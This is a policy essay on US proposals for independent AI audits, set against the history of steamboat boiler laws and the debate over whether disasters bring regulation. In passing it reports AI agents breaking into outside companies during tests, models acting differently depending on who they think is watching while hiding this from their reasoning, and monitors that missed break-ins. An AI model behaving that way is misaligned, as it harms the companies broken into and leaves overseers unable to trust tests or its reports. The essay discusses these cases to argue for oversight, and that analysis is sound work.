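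Anthropic has been circulating a draft bill of its own. Politico obtained it in October, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises Politico's report. Under the draft, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine a developer and its frontier models. The developer could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the results. An evaluator who found certain kinds of imminent risk would have to tell the department within 72 hours of completing the assessment.

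Under that last phrase, an evaluator who found something alarming in the first week of a two-month review would not have to report it until the review ended.

Under Anthropic's proposal, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. California's law has similar thresholds, but uses them to decide what companies must report and prevent. The agents that broke into Hugging Face probably wouldn't have met Anthropic's thresholds.

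The draft would also pre-empt some state laws. Anthropic's spokesperson called the proposals "sensible policies" that the company had advocated since June. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. The June export controls lend some support to the second claim. The Commerce Department acted against Anthropic's models because there was a way to bypass their safeguards, and it would have had a hard time proving that more than 50 people were in imminent danger.

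The draft is still stronger than the accord in one respect. Evaluators would have to warn the government about the worst findings, while under the accord the auditor's reports go to the company's own board.

### The chances of a law

On September 29, the day of the accord, one senator objected to a bill for mandatory reviews and stopped it from passing quickly. The Senate can pass a bill that way only if nobody objects, but the bill's supporters can still seek an ordinary vote.

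Senator Ashurst's 1928 filibuster led to an outside review of the Boulder Canyon plans because California's representatives needed Congress to approve the dam and so had a reason to compromise. AI developers can train their next model without new legislation, so a delay in Congress does them little harm, and supporters of mandatory audits have much less to bargain with.

Trump still opposes federal legislation, Duball reports, and Johnson has said that agreement in Congress is "elusive". Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control Congress, which should help such bills get hearings and votes. The bills would still need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override his veto.

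Some Republicans are interested. On November 19, House members started an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, co-chaired by Moran, Beyer and George Whitesides, a California Democrat. Seven of its 26 founding members are Republicans, according to *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026). The founders cited the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents as evidence that Congress needed to understand the risks better. A caucus is an informal group that can't send a bill to the floor, but it can bring in experts to brief members who aren't on the relevant committees. That seems useful while lawmakers are still learning what AI evaluators do, as News From The States reported in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all* (2026).

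### Who could do the audits?

Engineering geology already had textbooks and experienced practitioners when Congress asked for geologists in 1928. AI auditing is much younger. A handful of organisations do most of the public work on frontier models, and they differ in who pays them:

- Irregular is a business, and the developers whose models it tests are its customers.
- METR, Redwood Research and Transluce are nonprofits, which depend largely on donations.
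- The UK's AI Security Institute is part of the British government.

Outside reviewers' access depends on the developer. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to very different terms for the outside reviews of their break-ins, and both could have refused to be reviewed.

Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that no standard exists for what a rigorous audit of a frontier model involves. ISO, the international standards body, published a more general standard for managing AI within an organisation in 2023, and ISACA, an association of information systems auditors, has offered a credential in AI auditing since 2025. These suit a bank that wants to check how it uses a chatbot for loans, but they don't explain how to find out whether a model will attack a real company during a test. In the United States, nobody needs a licence to work as an AI auditor.

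The auditors' lack of a licence is probably the smallest of these problems. The geologists who reviewed dams around 1930 had no licence either, and a few men handled most of the big cases. A fairly small number of auditors could likewise be enough for six companies at first.

The shortage could still be severe if audits are to be thorough. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs someone to match every role on the development team. The team can't audit a part of the work that none of its members understands. People with those skills are also the ones developers most want to hire. The companies gave themselves four weeks to find an auditor, so they will probably turn to firms they already know.

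The harder problem is that a model's behaviour can depend on who it thinks it is talking to, whereas the St. Francis conglomerate fell apart in water whoever tested it. In August 2026 Transluce reported that frontier models behaved differently on the same tasks when researchers changed only the user's identity. Their answers tended to be more cautious with employees of AI companies. The effects were small on average, but newer models no longer reveal in their written reasoning that they have recognised the person, so an auditor can't easily correct for them.

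Chiodo wants auditors to sample a model's behaviour when it hasn't detected that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replies that random samples don't help anyone anticipate new problems. Both are right. An audit would need samples of ordinary use to show how a model behaves when nothing indicates a test, and deliberate tests to look for dangers that haven't yet occurred.

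### The case for compulsory outside audits

The break-ins are the best argument for audits, because an outsider with modest skills could have prevented several of them. An auditor could have checked the internet connection before the tests at Irregular with existing tools, without needing a theory of how models think.

Voluntary audits also leave out companies that don't volunteer. In September, Schiff (2026) argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* for independent monitors inside AI companies and for legislation requiring every company to accept them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had proposed something similar the day before. Under his proposal, evaluators at Anthropic would get about as much access as the company's own risk teams and could publish what they found. But a later chief executive could withdraw that access, much as the Bureau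 of Reclamation stopped using outside consultants before Teton.

In a September 16 letter to Senate leaders, published by ARI (2026), a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund asked for audits that were "both mandatory and conducted independently". The coalition also asked the government to set the safety standards, so that auditors wouldn't just check companies against the companies' own rules.

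### The case against

Auditors might miss the problem and leave everyone more confident than before. Six of the 141,006 test runs in Anthropic's first review contained a break-in. If an auditor reads a randomly chosen fraction *f* of the runs, the chance of missing all six is about (1 − *f*)⁶. To reduce that chance to 5 percent, the auditor would have to read about 39 percent of the runs, or roughly 55,000. Software can search far more records than a person, but Anthropic's own monitors missed one of the known cases.

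Outside dam inspectors made comparable mistakes at Oroville and Baldwin Hills. A certificate could do some harm if it led officials and customers to stop asking questions, or if a developer used it in court as evidence of reasonable care.

Conflicts of interest are a second worry. Auditors have a reason to go easy on clients who can replace them. Most of the bills and laws try to address this by banning fees that depend on the result, but an auditor may still want to be rehired the next year. Embedding evaluators in a company gives them better access but can make the problem worse. Chiodo describes auditors who get a desk, join the staff for Friday drinks and find it hard to criticise their new friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls it "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". The same could happen to the government evaluators that the SAFE AI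 Act would place inside companies, though the government could rotate them.

Amodei's proposal would let Anthropic redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive material from what auditors publish, but not a finding just because it was unfavourable. Edwards still expects decisions about redaction to be political and commercial. Some secrecy is hard to avoid, since a full account of how an agent escaped could help someone repeat it. A regulator with access to the unredacted report could check whether the company had hidden more than it needed to.

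Trump made a simpler objection, that models are so complex that it is "very hard" for an outsider to examine them. This fairly describes how hard it is to judge a model's alignment, but it is a poor reason not to check a sandbox, a list of who can reach the internet or a log of security alerts.

Congress could therefore require audits of a developer's controls now, and wait for better methods before relying on auditors to say whether a model itself is safe. The accord's wording about assessing whether controls work fits this approach, but the December wording about monitoring "model safety" describes work that auditors cannot yet fully do.

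Financial auditing offers a partial answer to the conflict over fees. US companies have long paid their own auditors. In 2002, after the Enron accounting scandal, Congress set up a board to inspect those auditors and barred them from selling many other services to the companies they audit. A regulator could also choose the AI auditor and charge the developer for the work. New York will fund its new AI office by charging developers, so it wouldn't need a new way to collect the money.

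## Would an AI disaster bring lasting rules? The arguments

People who want Congress to regulate AI sometimes argue that it will act only after a disaster. Drug and aviation safety rules offer precedents. In 1937 a liquid medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed about 100 Americans, and the next year Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. Aviation authorities tightened their rules after repeated crashes, and flying is now very safe. If AI follows the same pattern, strict laws will come once it has hurt enough people.

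Some of the people most worried about AI think that waiting for this is a bad plan.

### Should anyone count on a warning shot?

Holly Elmore founded PauseAI US, which campaigns for a pause in developing the most advanced AI. In *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry*, Elmore (2025) complains that people on her own side keep telling her to hope for warning shots. She thinks a disaster moves people to act only if they already know what it would mean, can recognise it quickly and can see what to do next.

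She imagines an AI that runs hospital equipment and lets several thousand intensive-care patients die. The news comes out one hospital at a time. One hospital blames a power cut, another blames a faulty update, and a victim's family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the real cause, much of the public has lost interest, and some people are debating whether doctors should have kept such patients alive.

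A reader comment on Elmore's essay quotes the writer Gwern, who calls a warning shot "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". A near miss does little harm, so anyone who wants to can take it as proof that the danger is small. For example, industry critics blamed the 2026 break-ins on careless security, while the founders of the new House caucus saw them as evidence of serious risk.

The laws on companion chatbots are some evidence against Elmore. Few of the legislators who supported them needed a theory of how AI becomes dangerous to see that a chatbot shouldn't discuss suicide methods with a child. Her conditions matter more when the visible harm is only a sign of a larger, different one.

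Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that an AI much more capable than people would kill everyone. On a companion page, *Will there be warning shots?*, they doubt that a clear warning will come, because such an AI wouldn't make a clumsy attempt first. Any disaster that people survive will almost certainly come from a weaker system, and developers could treat it as a reason to build more capable ones. If a terrorist tricked a model into helping with a biological weapon, its developer could argue that a smarter model would have seen through the trick.

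Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that governments would respond well. Researchers still dispute whether COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory, but the possibility didn't lead governments to ban experiments that make viruses more dangerous. After the September 11 attacks, the United States toppled the largely unrelated government of Iraq, because some officials already wanted to. Yudkowsky and Soares think that politicians might use a minor AI accident in the same way to ban superintelligence, but only if they had prepared beforehand.

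Other campaigners think that no disaster is necessary. They argue that politicians could wait for most of the accidents that led to regulation because their own lives weren't at stake, whereas an AI catastrophe could kill them too. They also point out that governments understood what an atomic bomb could do before anyone had exploded one. This example is weak support for their case, because those governments hurried to build the bomb. The three states' frontier AI laws are better evidence because they came before the break-ins, though none of them requires a developer to get approval for a model.

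Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disagree with all of these campaigners about how dangerous AI is. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, and think people can keep control of it without drastic measures. They want governments to build resilience, the ability to limit and absorb harm, through steps such as incident reporting, early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers. These steps would be useful whether or not AI is as dangerous as Yudkowsky and Soares believe.

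Requiring a licence to build powerful AI would be the closest equivalent to California's 1929 dam law. Some opponents argue that it would leave the technology with a few companies, so that a flaw in one model could affect everyone who relied on it.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think the risks come mainly from how people use AI rather than from how companies develop it. The break-ins during training and testing are evidence against this view, but the incident reporting they favour would have helped in cases like Google's.

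### How often disasters change the law

Nobody seems to have a reliable figure for the share of disasters that lead to new laws. Studies of particular kinds of disaster give little reason to expect a disaster to lead to one.

Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021), in *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*, compared 85 countries whose governments had rated their own progress on 22 measures for reducing disaster risk. About three quarters of the countries reported some improvement. Countries with unusually frequent or severe floods, storms and similar events in 2007–2011 made no more progress over the next four years than the others, and generally did slightly worse. Chile and Japan had both suffered badly by their own historical standards, but Chile's average score rose by 0.85 on a five-point scale while Japan's barely moved.

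This is weak evidence about dams or AI, because governments may rate themselves too favorably and companies don't cause storms. It does suggest that the amount of harm is a poor guide to whether reform will follow.

Mass shootings are a closer comparison, because legislators can pass laws about guns. Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin found in *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* that one mass shooting leads to 15 percent more gun bills being introduced in that state over the next year. But they found no significant effect on the number of laws tightening restrictions. Where Republicans controlled the legislature, the number of laws loosening restrictions doubled.

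A rush of bills, like the one in Congress after the break-ins, is weak evidence that a law is coming. Poliquin and his colleagues counted more than 20,000 state firearm bills and nearly 3,200 enacted laws between 1990 and 2014, or about one law for every six bills. An AI disaster could also produce laws that speed up AI development, if legislators decided the country needed better AI to defend itself.

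In *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, Birkland (2019) argues that a large event becomes a symbol that each side interprets in its own way, and that there is "no guarantee that the event will yield any policy change". He used to think that a disaster made the causes of a problem clearer and so narrowed the choice of solutions.

Birkland's cases suggest that a disaster's effect on the law depends on how visible the damage is and what the legislature has the power to do. The Exxon Valdez spill, which broke a deadlock in Congress that he puts at fourteen years, left oil on birds and beaches in a wilderness. Three Mile Island did no visible damage, so the nuclear industry could tell Congress that its backup systems had worked. After the 1999 shooting at Columbine High School, people blamed guns, video games and bad parenting, among other things. Congress settled on harsher penalties and money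 for school security because it could easily legislate on those.

The break-ins look more like Three Mile Island than the St. Francis failure. St. Francis had visible victims, and the state had clear authority to remove an exemption plainly stated in the law.

### Steamboat boilers

American steamboats blew up for decades before Congress passed a law that worked. Most of the explosions happened at or near docks. The pump that fed water to the boilers ran off the main drive shaft, so it stopped when the boat did, but crews kept the fires going to save time. As the water level fell, the fire could overheat the exposed metal until it gave way.

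After the steamboat Aetna exploded in New York harbour in 1824, killing 13 people, a bill in Congress failed. Alabama required inspections in 1826 and several other states followed, but their laws covered only travel within each state and had almost no effect, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*. After the Helen McGregor killed about 60 people near Memphis in 1830, the government paid for research. Scientists at the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia ran experiments from 1831 to 1836, including blowing up boilers in a quarry. They disproved a popular theory that the water in boilers turned into explosive hydrogen. But the institute printed only 500 separate copies of the report, and few people on the rivers knew of it.

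On April 25, 1838, all four boilers of the steamboat Moselle exploded at Cincinnati, killing about 150 people. The U.S. Congress passed its first steamboat safety law that July. On paper, the law required specialists, because owners needed an inspector's certificate to get a licence. Federal judges had to appoint inspectors who were "skilled and competent" and had no stake in making engines or boilers.

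The law failed anyway. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, explain that it gave inspectors no criteria for judging a boiler. Inspectors' only income from the job was the $5 that owners paid them per visit, and many inspections were careless or fraudulent. Even an honest inspector could learn very little about a boiler just by looking at it.

In 1852 Congress tried again.

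| | 1838 law | 1852 law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disaster shortly before | Moselle, about 150 deaths | Henry Clay, at least 70 deaths |
| Who paid for inspections | The boat's owner | The federal government |
| How inspectors tested boilers | As they saw fit | Yearly, with water at one and a half times working pressure |
| Highest working pressure | No limit | 110 pounds per square inch |
| Pilots and engineers | No licence | Licensed after an examination of their competence |

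The pressure test made the biggest practical difference. An inspector filled the boiler with water and raised the pressure, so a weak boiler would fail during the test instead of on a trip. The U.S. Congress also barred officials from issuing papers to a passenger steamer until it met the new rules.

In *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, a law review note about lessons for AI, Lindsey (2026) argues that the 1852 law still lacked central enforcement. In 1865 the steamboat *Sultana*, badly overloaded and running with a poorly repaired boiler, exploded on the Mississippi. Lindsey puts the deaths at more than 1,700. Congress strengthened central control in 1871 and let inspectors limit the number of passengers.

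Lindsey's history needs some correction. The Henry Clay burned, but the note says it exploded. The note also dates the federal inspection service to 1871, while Langlois and colleagues date it to 1852. Mystic Seaport's *Steamboat Regulatory Documents* supports the earlier date, recording that the 1852 law provided for nine supervising inspectors appointed by the President. The 1871 law extended that system.

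### Did the steamboat laws work?

Langlois and colleagues estimated how far people travelled on the western rivers each year and compared this with the number of explosions. They found no measurable effect from the 1838 law. After the 1852 law, explosions per mile fell below what the earlier trend predicted, by 77 percent in 1853 and 42 percent in 1860. The shrinking gap suggests that the law partly sped up improvements that would have come later anyway.

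Explosions per mile had also fallen by more than three quarters between the late 1820s and the years just before 1852, without an effective law. Builders had improved the boilers, and more boats were using a separate pump that kept working at the dock. That pump may have caused some of the drop after 1852.

Langlois and colleagues conclude that safety was steadily improving before regulation, which is right about explosions but doubtful about deaths. By their figures, explosions per mile fell by about 21 percent between 1839–45 and 1846–52, but deaths per mile rose by about 31 percent. The average explosion killed seven people in the earlier period and twelve in the later one, probably because boats had become bigger and more crowded. AI agents could likewise fail less often but do more damage each time.

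People at the time may have thought the danger was even worse. According to *Steamboat Act of 1852*, an encyclopedia entry, seven boiler explosions killed more than 700 people in the eight months before the second law. Langlois and colleagues' data imply about 240 deaths from explosions on the western rivers in all of 1852, so the figure of 700 probably includes deaths from fires and collisions.

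Lindsey compares the 1838 law with SB 1047, California's vetoed AI bill, because both left important details to be decided later. The comparison is only partly fair, because SB 1047 would have had one state agency fill in the details for everyone, whereas in 1838 each inspector decided alone and was paid by the owner. The 1852 law and California's 1929 dam law also gave inspectors a lot of discretion. Discretion seems to work when inspectors have a real test to apply and don't depend on the people they inspect. AI auditors who are paid by developers and have no agreed standard for an audit look more like the inspectors of 1838.

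### A disaster may be too large to learn from

Aviation became safer because engineers could study the wreckage after each crash, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect the AI disaster they fear most to leave nobody alive to learn from it. A smaller catastrophe could also leave a government too busy to make reforms. Nohrstedt and colleagues cite research showing that countries with frequent large disasters tend to spend on recovery at the expense of prevention.

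Narayanan and Kapoor answer that small failures will come first. Organisations try AI on unimportant jobs before trusting it with dangerous ones, so they should notice early if a system misreads its instructions. Narayanan and Kapoor also give an example of regulators learning from an event that killed nobody, the Flash Crash of 2010. American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, and automated trading probably played a part. Regulators then introduced new limits, including circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too far.

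This answer works for faults that look the same at every size, like a weak boiler, but less well when conditions change. The Hollywood dam's design failed when it was reused on different rock at St. Francis. An AI agent that behaves well in a minor job may behave differently once it has more power, especially if it can tell when people are testing it.

If the worst case is as bad as Yudkowsky and Soares think, the rules have to come before it. Lesser incidents could still persuade people to write those rules but, as Elmore argues, only if people took the incidents seriously.

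### The cause may be disputed or hidden

Elmore's hospital story is plausible because AI incidents leave less obvious damage than a dam failure. Hugging Face couldn't tell at first whose agent had broken in, and many other victims hadn't noticed anything.

The usual reply is that legislators don't need to know exactly why something failed. In 1929 they relied on what was probably a mistaken account of how St. Francis collapsed, and the law still worked. In the debates before 1852, people were confused about why boilers exploded, but a pressure test finds a weak boiler whatever made it weak. Checking a sandbox's internet connection likewise doesn't require knowing the exact cause of a failure.

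That reply assumes people know what kind of thing failed. Everyone in 1928 knew that a dam had broken, and they disagreed only about why. In Elmore's story, people don't know that an AI was involved, so nobody would think to regulate AI. Incident reports and complete records of what AI agents do would help reveal an AI's involvement, but companies have to start keeping them before the disaster.

Outsiders sometimes expose what the people responsible would rather hide. Soviet officials said nothing when a reactor at Chernobyl exploded in April 1986, but two days later workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout. Within five months governments had agreed on a treaty requiring countries to report such accidents. Independent researchers, also outsiders, traced several of the 2026 incidents to OpenAI.

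Not knowing why models misbehave remains a bigger problem for rules about the models themselves. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers traced the probable source to damaged wiring near a leaking coolant pipe and redesigned the cabin. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI developers can't trace and fix faults this way, and instead retrain a model until its bad behaviour becomes rare. Anthropic's failure to find a single cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning supports their argument. A regulator could require better containment today, but would have trouble writing a rule for how to train a trustworthy model.

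### Rules made in haste may fix the wrong fault

The September 11 hijackers got weapons past airport checks and broke into unlocked cockpits. Congress addressed both problems, but its first big response was the Patriot Act, which made terrorism easier to prosecute. Birkland notes that conservatives had wanted many of its provisions for years. Congress passed it more than a year before the government set up a commission to investigate the attacks.

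The steamboat laws suggest that haste is not the main problem with laws passed after a disaster. Congress passed the 1838 law, which failed, 73 days after the Moselle exploded, and the 1852 law, which worked, only 33 days after the Henry Clay burned. By 1852 Congress was much better placed to write a law. The Commissioner of Patents had published 10,000 copies of long extracts from the Franklin Institute's research in 1849, and western boat owners themselves wanted a better inspection system.

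Campaigners can therefore reply that people should draft good rules before a disaster, as the Reclamation Board did in California and as members of Congress are doing now. But the Patriot Act was also largely ready in advance. Having a proposal ready saves time, though someone still has to check whether it would have prevented the disaster.

Broad powers of inspection, like those that let California catch bad spillways, are safer than a narrow technical fix. After 1852 the Treasury Department introduced a boiler safety device called the Evans guard. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) treats it as a failure that working engineers resisted. The inspection service survived the mistake because it had other ways to make boilers safer.

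Congress can also correct a bad law, but it took fourteen years to do so for steamboats. Langlois and colleagues' figures imply that boiler explosions killed about 1,560 people on the western rivers from 1839 to 1852, while the first law was in force.
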